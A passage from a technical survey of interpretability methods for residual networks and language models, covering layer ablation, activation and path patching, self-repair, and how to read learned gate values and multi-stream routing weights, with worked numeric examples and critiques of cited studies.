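Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained the same facts differently. They pointed out that the ensemble account does not explain how a block can still work when its input has changed. They proposed that all the blocks between two changes of state size estimate the same features. The first block gives a rough estimate and the others improve it, so deleting a block lowers the quality of the next block's input without changing its meaning. This also explains why the blocks that change the state's size are harder to remove.

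The idea can be stated as a condition on averages. If a_k is a feature's value after block k and A is the value it is converging to, the error a_k − A should average zero over inputs. The average change each block makes to that feature must then also be zero. In a 50-layer residual network tested on 5,000 images, the average error was close to zero in three of the four groups of blocks, and its spread shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weak evidence if the group's last state is used as A, because any running sum gets closer to its final value as fewer terms remain.

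The two accounts differ most clearly in what later layers do after a deletion. Suppose the correct value of a feature is 10, the state starts at 0, and each of three layers adds half the remaining distance to the state. In a pure ensemble, the layers would instead add fixed amounts.

| | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 writes | Layer 3 writes | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
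| Without layer 2, ensemble | 5 | – | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Without layer 2, refinement | 5 | – | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Both networks survive the deletion, so the extra error alone cannot distinguish them. An experimenter has to record the later writes.

### How language models use their depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested by intervention which paths matter, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. They skipped one layer, let the change run through the rest of the model, and measured how much the vector that each later layer adds to the residual stream changed, relative to its length. They kept the largest change over all tokens and prompts so that a rarely used dependency would still show up.

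Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers wrote, while skipping one in the second half changed it little but affected the output just as much. When they skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen position, layers in the second half had almost no effect on the tokens after it, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half refines the prediction for the current token and computes little that later tokens use.

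Late layers that barely respond to one another resemble the ensemble in the table. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reaches a similar view using a different approach. It explains why loss falls in inverse proportion to depth by proposing that similar layers are averaged. The refinement account has some support too. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the top predictions in early layers are mostly frequent words, which later layers replace with words that fit the context. Part of this pattern may come from the decoder, since a lens can favour certain tokens regardless of the text.

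Csordás and colleagues also computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in multi-step questions, although they had expected harder problems to use deeper layers. They then fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seems to spread the same kind of computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirmed that models underuse their depth across model sizes, training methods and tasks. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also found weak late layers in protein models, except in ESM3, whose weakest layers are mainly the earliest.

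Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave a partial reply in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* They suspected that loosely defined difficulty and averages over many tokens had hidden the effect, so they used short family stories in which the model has to combine 2 to 10 relationships and answer with one token. In several of the larger models they tested, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer became readable several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. They call this evidence limited, and they did not repeat the test on the 70B model, since their largest model had 14 billion parameters. Models that they fully retrained on the task adapted their depth more clearly but lost their general language ability.

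Whether a layer looks dispensable also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing a single layer can sharply reduce scores in maths and programming while hardly affecting summaries. According to *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), shallow layers look most important when tests score the likelihood of given answers, but middle and deep layers are needed when the model must generate an answer. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that pruned models stop benefiting from longer reasoning.

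The position of the deleted layers also matters. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) compared two ways of skipping eight layers in LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by diffusion. The model kept 94% of its maths score when the method avoided skipping consecutive layers, and 40% when the method allowed it. Deleting layers one at a time therefore cannot show that a group of layers is unnecessary.

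### Choosing a replacement for a write

Deleting a layer is the same as replacing what it writes with zeros. This is called **zero ablation**, and researchers also apply it to single heads and hidden units. It removes everything the component writes, including any constant part that later layers depend on.

**Mean ablation** replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset. This preserves the constant part of the output and removes what varies between inputs. The average may be a vector that the component never outputs. For example, a unit that outputs +1 and −1 equally often has an average of 0.

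**Resample ablation** replaces a component's write with the one it produced on another input, drawn at random. Each replacement is a vector the component actually writes, but it brings in content from the other input, so the experimenter has to average over several draws. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 prompts for each ablation. On average, the replacements cancelled the layer's direct effect on the output, but individual draws varied widely.

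### Activation patching, with a worked example

Activation patching chooses the other input deliberately, so that it differs from the first in one respect. Curth and colleagues, for instance, changed a single relationship in a story. A short version would be:

- Original: "Tom has a brother called Sam. Sam has a brother called Ben. Therefore, Ben is Tom's"
- Changed: "Tom has a father called Sam. Sam has a brother called Ben. Therefore, Ben is Tom's"

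The correct answer is "brother" for the first and "uncle" for the second. The experimenter runs the model on both stories and records all the states. The model then runs on the changed story again, but with one token's state after one layer replaced by its counterpart from the original. The later layers compute as usual. If D is the logit of "brother" minus the logit of "uncle", the recovery score is

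R = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. Suppose D is +3 on the original story and −2 on the changed one, so the denominator is 5. The patched runs might give these invented values:

| Layer | D, patching the changed word | R | D, patching the final token | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
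| 5 | +2.0 | 0.8 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | −1.5 | 0.1 | +2.5 | 0.9 |

After layer 5, most of the information that distinguishes the stories is still in the state of the changed word. After layer 12, neither that state nor the final token's state is enough to restore the answer, which suggests that other tokens, such as "Sam", already hold part of the information. By layer 20, most of it has reached the final token. Curth and colleagues found that the information left the changed word at an earlier layer in longer stories.

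The score can mislead when the denominator is small. If the two stories differed in D by only 0.2, a shift of 0.1 would count as a 50% recovery. Curth and colleagues kept only the stories in which the change altered the model's top answer. They also set negative scores to zero, which hides patches that push the model further from the original answer.

The direction of a patch can change whether a head appears to matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls a patch from the original run into the changed one **denoising** and the reverse **noising**. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If either of two heads can supply an answer on its own, corrupting one does nothing, but restoring one in a fully corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one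 removes the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

Patching every token at every layer takes one forward pass for each combination. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The method multiplies the difference between the recorded activations by the gradient of the output measure. The estimate assumes a linear response, so important results need to be confirmed with a real patch.

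### Patching one path

Patching a component's output changes what every later component reads from it. Path patching changes the output of one sender only as seen by one receiver. In an additive stream, the basic operation is

r′ = r + (w′_s − w_s)

where r is the receiver's normal input before normalisation, w_s is the sender's normal write, and w′_s is its write on the other prompt. In a design with other update rules, the bracket is multiplied by the coefficient of the write in the receiver's input, with the routing weights held at their recorded values.

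*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and record the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's altered output in place and all other attention heads frozen at their original outputs. Save what the receiver computes.
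3. Run the original prompt a last time, changing only the receiver to the saved value and letting everything after it respond.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the intact model.

Step 2 leaves the MLPs unfrozen, so the measured effect includes routes from sender to receiver through MLPs but excludes those through other heads. Freezing the MLPs as well would isolate the route along the skip path. A "direct" effect can therefore cover different paths in different analyses. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method into a formalism for claims that certain paths account for a behaviour.

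Csordás and colleagues applied a simpler version to whole layers. They subtracted one layer's write from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the change spread. The resulting map showed which layers build directly on which earlier ones, including some much earlier.

### Blocking attention between tokens

An experimenter can test whether content moves from one token to another by blocking the attention between them. Setting their score to minus infinity before the softmax gives the pair a weight of zero, but the remaining weights grow because they must sum to one. If a token attends to three others with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. An effect may then come from the extra attention to the remaining tokens rather than from the loss of the blocked content. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids this but makes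 the head's output smaller. Running both versions helps to distinguish the effect of the lost content from that of the extra attention.

Information can still pass between a blocked pair of tokens if a third token attends to the first and the second attends to the third. If blocking has no effect, the content may have taken this route or moved at a layer outside the blocked range. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a milder intervention that gives every permitted token the same weight, so the chosen heads still move content between tokens but no longer select it.

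### States the model never meets

An intervention can damage a model by producing a state unlike any that the later layers received in training. The path then looks more important than it is, because adding noise of the same size would also have changed the output. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) warns of this for zero ablation in particular. Resampling reduces the problem but does not remove it, since a write that is normal on its own can still form an unusual combination with the other writes in the stream.

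A useful control for an ablation is a disturbance of equal size without the relevant content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested an image model with control disturbances that had the same length and position as the ablation. One version also kept the size of each coordinate but flipped signs at random. If the real ablation does no more harm than such controls, its effect is weak evidence of what the block computed.

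*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the method used to corrupt a prompt can change which components seem to matter. It recommends replacing words with similar ones, as in the family stories, because adding random noise to the embeddings may put the model in an abnormal state.

### The choice of metric

An effect that is clear in the logits can be hard to see in the probabilities. When only two answers are possible, lowering the logit difference from 6 to 4 reduces the probability of the favoured answer from 99.8% to 98.2%, while lowering it from 1 to −1 reduces the probability from 73% to 27%. The logit difference falls by 2 in both cases, but the probability changes much less when the model is already confident. Accuracy is even coarser because it changes only when the top answer does.

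*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends several metrics, including one that is roughly linear in the logits. But a logit difference compares only two tokens. A patch that makes the model predict "the" instead of either "brother" or "uncle" could leave the difference between those two answers unchanged, so the experimenter should also check their combined probability.

### Self-repair

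Later layers can partly make up for a removed component, which makes the component look less important than it was. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model that completed factual statements. They compared each layer's direct effect on the top token's logit with the change in that logit after ablating the layer. For most layers and prompts, the change was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 increased the direct effect of the attention in layer 20. Late MLPs that had been lowering the same logit also lowered it less. The model had never trained with layers or units switched off at random, so such training did not cause the compensation.

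Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If resampling removes that contribution but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, though sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens, so an average repair rate cannot be used to correct an individual result.

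Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, because the state is usually shorter without the head and the smaller divisor enlarges the rest. With S and S′ as the divisors before and after ablation, and no other response, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

If the logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens tested with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. The rest of the repair came partly from small groups of MLP units that normally counteract the head. The damping that Patrawala and colleagues observed between neighbouring layers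 also hides part of a component's effect.

Self-repair is consistent with the finding that late layers barely respond to one another, because a later layer's response can be a small part of its total output and still point mostly along the direction of the correct token.

Outside language models, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Performance often fell immediately after the intervention and recovered in later layers, though interventions in early layers of one of the models usually caused lasting damage.

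After a component is removed, freezing all later components at their recorded outputs shows the removed component's direct effect, and letting them recompute shows how much they compensate. Detecting backups requires removing components together. If removing head A lowers the output logit by 0.2, removing head B lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 0.9, then each head largely compensates for the loss of the other, and ablating them only separately would miss most of their importance.

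### Repair, or a response that was there all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the response called "self-repair" is already present in the intact model and that ablation only exposes it, although the term suggests that a component switches on when another fails. The refinement example above works this way. Layer 3 always writes (10 − x)/2, where x is the state it reads, so its write grows when layer 2 is missing.

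To test this, the researchers varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two MLP units per model that carried over half of the verdict. For a pair of matching statements, let a be such a unit's activation on the statement in question, a′ its activation on the opposite one, and m the midpoint. Setting the activation to v corresponds to a dose of

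λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose λ is +1 in the intact model, 0 when the unit no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the unit has its value for the opposite statement. Suppose the unit's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zero ablation on the true statement then gives λ = 2(2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2. The ablation was meant to remove the signal, but it pushed the activation past its value for the false statement. If the activations had been 1 and −1, the same ablation would have given a dose of 0. Zero, mean and resample ablation all apply a different dose to each prompt, which may explain some of the noise in earlier measurements.

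For doses between −1 and +1, a later unit's contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

where γ is the strength of its coupling to the first unit. A component that only switched on after a failure would give a flat line with a sudden rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of −1, 0 and +1 and then predicted the results at ±0.5. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of 81 later units and directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the first unit's signal. The size of the slope also tended to be greater where the weights showed a closer match between what the first unit writes and what the later one reads. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's measurements.

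The study covers a single task with a one-word answer, and the researchers selected the later units for their link to words about truth and falsity, so the share of opposing units may differ elsewhere. In the GPT-2 small circuit for completing names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule. An analyst can repeat the ablation at several strengths before describing a later layer as a backup, to see whether the layer responds gradually or only once the signal is gone.

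## Interpreting the values of learned gates

Ablating a signal at several strengths shows how the output depends on that signal's size. A learned gate varies the size from input to input in normal operation. The gate value is only a multiplier, so the amount that passes also depends on the size of the incoming signal, and its effect depends on how later layers respond to it. Recording gate values takes almost no extra computation, but a heatmap of them can be mistaken for a map of what passes through the model.

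### Highway networks

Srivastava and colleagues drew such maps for two highway networks in 2015, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each network had 49 highway layers with 50 transform gates per layer. A transform gate overwrites its coordinate when open.

The gate biases started at −2 in the digit network and −4 in the photograph network. To the researchers' surprise, most of them fell further during training. In the photograph network, the early layers had the lowest biases but the most active gates on average. A low bias does not necessarily keep a gate shut, because the bias alone determines the gate's value only when the input is zero. With a bias of −4, that value is 0.02, but if an image makes Wx equal to 6, the gate rises to 0.88.

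Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the low biases made the gates selective. A single image opened only a few gates, and different images opened different ones. Gate activity also varied by class, and for the digits 0 and 7 the average in the first 15 layers differed substantially from the overall average. Averaging over images can hide this selectivity. A gate that takes the value 0.9 on one image in three and 0.05 on the rest has the same mean as a gate fixed at 0.33.

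To find out which layers mattered, the researchers closed all the gates in one layer at a time. In the digit network, closing an early layer raised the error significantly, while closing any one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect. In the photograph network, closing any one of the first 40 or so layers noticeably hurt performance. In both networks, the layers that mattered were also the ones where the maps showed the state changing most.

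### Gates in recurrent networks

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, studied the gates of LSTMs that predicted the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. An LSTM updates its memory cells by

c_t = f ⊙ c_{t−1} + i ⊙ g

where g is new content, i is the input gate and f is the forget gate. Despite its name, the forget gate preserves the old content when it is near 1. A third gate, the output gate, scales what the rest of the network receives from the cell.

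Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells worked as nearly perfect accumulators. No forget gate stayed below 0.1, and no output gate stayed open or closed throughout. In the first layer of all their models, gates seldom reached either extreme, which the researchers could not explain.

A threshold of 0.9 for counting a gate as open is coarse, because the gate acts at every step. One of the cells tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks, in one case for about 230 characters. If nothing renews the content, a forget gate of 0.91 leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it after 230 steps, a gate of 0.99 leaves 10%, and a gate of 0.999 leaves 79%, although all three count as open.

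The properties the researchers could name, such as being inside quotation marks or position in a line, came from the cells' contents, not the gates. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) applied the same counts to a gated recurrent unit, a simpler alternative to the LSTM, and cautioned that the results are hard to interpret.

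### GateSkip

In language models, the most detailed reading of gates on the branches of a residual stream comes from Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*. Their method, GateSkip, adds a gate to the output of every attention and MLP sublayer of a pretrained model:

x_{l+1} = x_l + g_l ⊙ w_l, with g_l = σ(W_l x_l + b_l)

The skip path has no gate. Every bias starts at 5, which makes the gates about 0.993, so the model initially behaves almost as before. Fine-tuning then updates all the weights to minimize the usual prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the gate values. The penalty pushes gate values down, while the prediction error pushes up the values of gates whose writes the model needs. The researchers therefore treat a gate value as a measure of importance.

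The gate depends only on the sublayer's input, so the model can compute it first and use it to determine whether to run the sublayer. GateSkip averages the gate's coordinates into one score per token and ranks the tokens by score. With a budget of 85%, the 15% of tokens with the lowest scores skip the sublayer. Their states pass through unchanged, and they reuse the attention keys and values of the layer below. During training the budget falls from 100% to 80%, so the model adapts to skipped tokens.

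The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over maths word problems and common-sense questions that the model answers by writing out its reasoning. The ungated model scored 30.97%.

| Compute saved | GateSkip | Random skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.53% | – |
| 5% | 23.05% | 10.30% |
| 10% | 22.57% | 2.20% |
| 15% | 22.14% | 1.67% |
| 25% | 17.67% | 0.67% |

Laitenberger and colleagues say that GateSkip saves up to 15% of compute while retaining more than 90% of baseline accuracy. That holds if the baseline is GateSkip without skipping. The score with skipping, 22.14, is 94% of that baseline's 23.53 but only 71% of the ungated model's score. Larger models lost a smaller share of their score to skipping, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 57.3% to 55.0% at the same compute saving.

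The large gap between GateSkip and random skipping may overstate how much the scores themselves contribute. The random version seems to be a plain Llama model, so it also lacks the training that helps GateSkip work with missing sublayers. Shuffling the scores between tokens in the trained GateSkip model would isolate their contribution.

Two further experiments affect how to interpret the gates. In the first, the researchers trained the gate to scale the sublayer's input instead of its output. The gate still computed its value from the same state, but accuracy at a 5% saving was 5.5% instead of 25.5%. A gate's usefulness as a score therefore depends on which signal it scaled during training. In the second, they froze the model and trained only the gates, and accuracy at a 15% saving fell from 23.2% to 12.7%. They infer that the model has to learn to store cues about relevance in its state.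 The gate values therefore describe the fine-tuned model and are poor evidence about the original Llama.

### What the GateSkip heatmaps support

In an appendix, Laitenberger and colleagues plot the mean gate value for every token and layer on two prompts. The first is an arithmetic problem about a man who sells five of his twenty horses. The start-of-sequence marker and punctuation had the highest values, followed by content words. Function words such as prepositions and articles had lower values, especially in later layers.

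Dataset-wide statistics partly support this interpretation. Across three question sets, the first token had the highest average gate value of any vocabulary item, about 0.01 above the next, while gaps between the following items were below 0.001. In the attention sublayers, numbers had higher gate values than other types of token in layers 6 to 9, and prepositions had consistently lower values. The MLP gates were high for nearly every type of token.

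The researchers suggest that the first token is an anchor that helps the model mark the boundaries of a context. They also think its high gates are evidence against a common account of the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to direct much of their attention to the first token. That account holds that the first token receives attention the heads do not need, and the researchers argue that the token would then be unimportant and have low gates. But a gate at the first token scales what sublayers write into that token's own state. Those writes may cause other tokens to attend to it, so high gates are compatible with both accounts.

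The second prompt asks for step-by-step instructions for building a chemical weapon. The words "chemical weapon" and "please" had especially high values. Laitenberger and colleagues take this as a possible sign of the model's "implicit safety heuristics" and speculate that the model is weighing the request against its politeness. They propose using such values for safety checks.

This interpretation rests on one prompt, with no matching harmless request, such as one for building a wooden table, for comparison. It also assumes that the model would refuse, but the model's answer is not reported. "Chemical weapon" is also the main content phrase of its sentence, and "please" follows a full stop. Either fact, rather than safety, might explain a high value.

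The differences in the heatmaps are also small. In one attention sublayer, gate values cluster around 0.685 and 0.692 for tokens the model would skip, and around 0.702 for tokens it would keep. No gate comes close to 0, and raising one from 0.69 to 0.70 makes the write only about 1.5% larger. Such differences can rank tokens for skipping, but the gates let a similar share of the write through for every token.

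### A multiplier and an amount

Differences in the size of the writes can easily outweigh differences in their gates. Suppose two sublayers write to the same stream:

| | Gate | Norm (length) of the write | Norm of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayer A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sublayer B | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |

A's gate is nine times as high as B's, yet B adds more than five times as much to the stream.

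Averaging a gate over its coordinates, as the GateSkip heatmaps do, can hide a similar difference within one write. If the write is (10, 0.1), gates of (0.9, 0.1) pass a vector of length about 9, and gates of (0.1, 0.9) pass a vector of length about 1. The mean gate is 0.5 in both cases.

The value of a gate is also partly arbitrary. Halving a gate and doubling the matrix that produces the write leaves the result unchanged. If training penalises large gate values but not large weights elsewhere, it can lower a gate from 1 to 0.7 and enlarge the write by 43% to compensate. A fall in the average gate value during training is therefore weak evidence that less is passing through.

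Normalisation can also restore the scale of a weakened signal. Take again the writes (3, 0) and (0, 4), whose sum is (0.85, 1.13) after normalisation. If gates reduce both writes to a tenth, the state becomes (0.3, 0.4), but the normalised state is still (0.85, 1.13), so the next sublayer receives the same input. If a gate reduces only the first write to a tenth, the normalised state is (0.11, 1.41). The first number falls by a factor of eight instead of ten, and the second rises by a quarter although its gate did not change. In models that normalise a sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, multiplying the whole output by a single factor before that normalisation has no effect.

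Even the amount that passes through a gate is an imperfect guide to importance, as research on attention weights has shown. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes 2019 experiments in which removing tokens with high attention weights often changed the prediction little, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes ruined it.

### Gated attention

Low gate values can accompany better performance, as Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found at Alibaba's Qwen team. They trained language models with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token, on 400 billion tokens, and put gates at five different places in the attention sublayer. The best place was directly after the weighted sum of values, before the output projection that writes to the stream:

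y′ = y ⊙ σ(Wx)

Here y is a head's output and x is the normalised state of the attending token. In the table, lower perplexity is better.

| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Head output, one gate per coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Head output, one gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Head output, gates shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
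| Values, one gate per coordinate | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Head output, same gates for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Head output, gates limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The value and output matrices were trained together with the gate, so a mean gate of 0.116 does not imply that attention contributes a ninth of what it does in the ungated model. Comparing rows is more informative. Gates that cannot respond to the input, or cannot fall below 0.5, bring less than half of the full improvement, so the ability to close selectively seems to matter.

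A gate between the value and output matrices also adds a nonlinearity. Without it, the two matrices amount to a single, restricted linear map. Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of nonlinearity by normalising each head's output instead of gating it. This lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two thirds of the way to the best result. A gate after the output projection, where GateSkip puts its attention gate, left perplexity almost unchanged at 6.017. Some of the benefit of a gate may therefore have little to do with blocking content.

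The fall in attention to the first token also changes how attention maps should be read. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head without a gate has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. A gated head can shrink its output instead. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report of an open language model with one gate per head, shows that the two are mathematically equivalent. If a is the gate's input before the sigmoid, s_j the attention score of token j and Z the sum of all exp(s_j), then

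σ(a) y = Σ_j exp(s_j) v_j / (Z + e^(−a) Z)

The extra term in the denominator acts like an additional token with a value vector of zero. A gate of 0.25 has the same effect as giving 75% of the attention to this token. An analyst comparing attention maps between gated and ungated models should first multiply the gated model's weights by the gate. A token with 40% of the attention in a head whose gate is 0.1 has an effective weight of 4%.

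### Gates that choose between text and image

Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking to Learn*, trained a small model on text and captioned images, with a gate that mixes two versions of each token's state:

h = g ⊙ h_text + (1 − g) ⊙ h_cross

The first version comes from the text alone, and the second also draws on the image through attention. On 1,034 tokens of held-out image descriptions, the gate weighted the image more heavily for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the text more heavily for conjunctions, punctuation and auxiliary verbs. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether groups differ in rank, gave H = 154.91 (p < 0.001), so differences this large would be very unlikely by chance.

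Single gate values can be hard to interpret even when there is a clear pattern across word classes. The correlation between gate values and ratings of how concrete a word is was −0.139, or about 2% of the variance in ranks. The mean gate was 0.343 for very concrete words, 0.471 for moderately abstract words and 0.427 for very abstract words, so it did not rise steadily with abstractness. Values within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.14. How much each state contributes also depends on its length. If g = 0.4, the text state has length 10 and the image-informed state has length 2, the text contributes 4 and the other state 1.2, even though the text has the smaller weight.

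The model also did not need the gate to perform well. A version without it scored slightly higher on a grammar test (74.70% against 74.33%) and on questions about images (50.58% against 50.02%). The gated version scored slightly higher on a test of matching captions to images (51.61% against 51.34%). The gate learned a regular pattern, but these scores give little evidence that the pattern improved the model.

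### Attenuating the residual path

All of these transformer gates act on branches or on what enters them. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, weakened the skip path itself:

x_{l+1} = α x_l + F_l(LayerNorm(x_l))

Their reason was that a token's state starts as the embedding of the current token but has to end as a prediction of the next one. Using a logit lens on Gemma-2-2B, they found that states resembled the current token until around layer 17 of 26, and only then began to resemble the next one. They suspected that the skip path carries the current token's embedding further than is useful.

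The tests used 12-layer models with 150 million parameters. Removing the skip path completely made training worse. Attenuating it at a single fixed layer helped most at the first layer and second most at the last. When the model learned how to distribute the attenuation across layers, starting from equal shares, almost all of it moved to the last layer. This version scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the baseline on four text datasets, a small gain reported without the spread over repeated runs.

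The learned distribution therefore did not settle on the layer where fixed attenuation had worked best. Its meaning at the last layer is also ambiguous. With α = 0.5, the final state is

0.5x + F = 0.5 (x + 2F)

and the normalisation before the output removes the common factor of 0.5. Halving the old state is then the same operation as doubling the last layer's write. The gate might be suppressing the current token, as Lys and colleagues propose, or it might be strengthening the last layer, and its value cannot distinguish between the two.

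### A checklist for gate values

An analyst needs a gate's formula to interpret its value, because the same number can have opposite meanings in different gates. *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, multiplies each head's output by 2σ(a), so a sigmoid value of 0.5 leaves the output unchanged. *SATFormer* (Gunasekaran, Wright and colleagues, 2026) lets every later layer add the first layer's attention values to its own, scaled by a gate with no upper limit. In a gated MLP with Swish, even a closed gate passes a small negative multiple of its signal.

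| Gate | Value near 0 | Value near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highway transform gate | Copies the old coordinate | Overwrites it |
| LSTM forget gate | Erases the cell | Keeps its content |
| GateSkip | Blocks the write | Adds it in full |
| *IMU-1*, sigmoid value | Blocks the head | Doubles its output |
| *Looking to Learn* | Uses the image-informed state | Uses the text state |
| *SATFormer* | Omits the first layer's value | Adds it in full; higher values add more |

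Four steps then lead from the value to a claim about the model:

1. Multiply the gate by the signal it scales, coordinate by coordinate, and record the norm of the result. If the claim concerns a particular output, take the dot product with that output's direction too, since a long write may be orthogonal to it.
2. Compare the same gate across many tokens. GateSkip ranks tokens separately in each layer because the typical gate value shifts by a few thousandths from layer to layer, enough to make a common threshold fail. A claim about a kind of content also needs matched texts without that content.
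3. Fix the gate at its average, or shuffle its values between tokens, and measure the change in the output. Shuffling preserves the range of values but breaks their link to the input. Gunasekaran and colleagues found that removing their gate's dependence on the input worsened prediction, which is evidence that its variation mattered.
4. Ablate the whole gated path and compare the damage with that from step 3. If fixing the gate raises the loss by 0.01 and removing the path raises it by 0.2, the model relies on the path but hardly on the gate's choices. If both changes are near zero, later layers may be compensating, so the ablation should be repeated with those layers frozen at their recorded outputs.

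## Measuring routing in models with several residual streams

A model with several residual streams needs more than one gate per sublayer. With four streams, each sublayer has 24 routing weights per token, counting the read weights, the write weights and the entries of the mixing matrix. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open language model with manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), has 86 sublayers, which makes 2,064 routing weights per token. Researchers therefore need summary measures to compare layers and models.

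### Four measures

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, define one set. They first turn the read or write weights h_j of a token into shares:

p_j = h_j / (h_1 + … + h_n)

This works in mHC because the weights cannot be negative. The original hyper-connections allow negative weights, so an analyst would have to use absolute values.

The **effective stream count** starts from the shares p̄_j, averaged over the tokens of a passage:

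n_eff = 1 / Σ_j p̄_j²

The effective stream count is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weight shares. It is 1 if one stream has all the weight and n if all n streams have equal weight. For shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so the count is 1/0.54 ≈ 1.85. A common alternative, the exponential of the entropy, gives 2.23 for the same shares, so counts from different papers may not be comparable.

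**Winner consistency** is the largest fraction of tokens in a passage that give their highest weight to the same stream. It can distinguish cases that have the same effective count. If half the tokens use only stream 1 and half use only stream 2, the effective count is 2 even though each token uses a single stream, and the consistency is 0.5. A consistency of 1 does not mean that one stream strongly dominates, since shares of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 at every token also produce it.

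**Identity deviation** measures how far a mixing matrix M is from leaving the streams alone:

δ(M) = (1/n²) Σ_jk |M_jk − I_jk|

In a doubly stochastic matrix, any weight a stream takes from the others reduces the weight on itself by the same amount, so each exchange counts twice in δ. With four streams, each new stream therefore takes an average fraction of 2δ from the other three. Averaging all four streams equally gives δ = 0.375.

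**Stream similarity** is the average cosine between the states of two streams, over all pairs:

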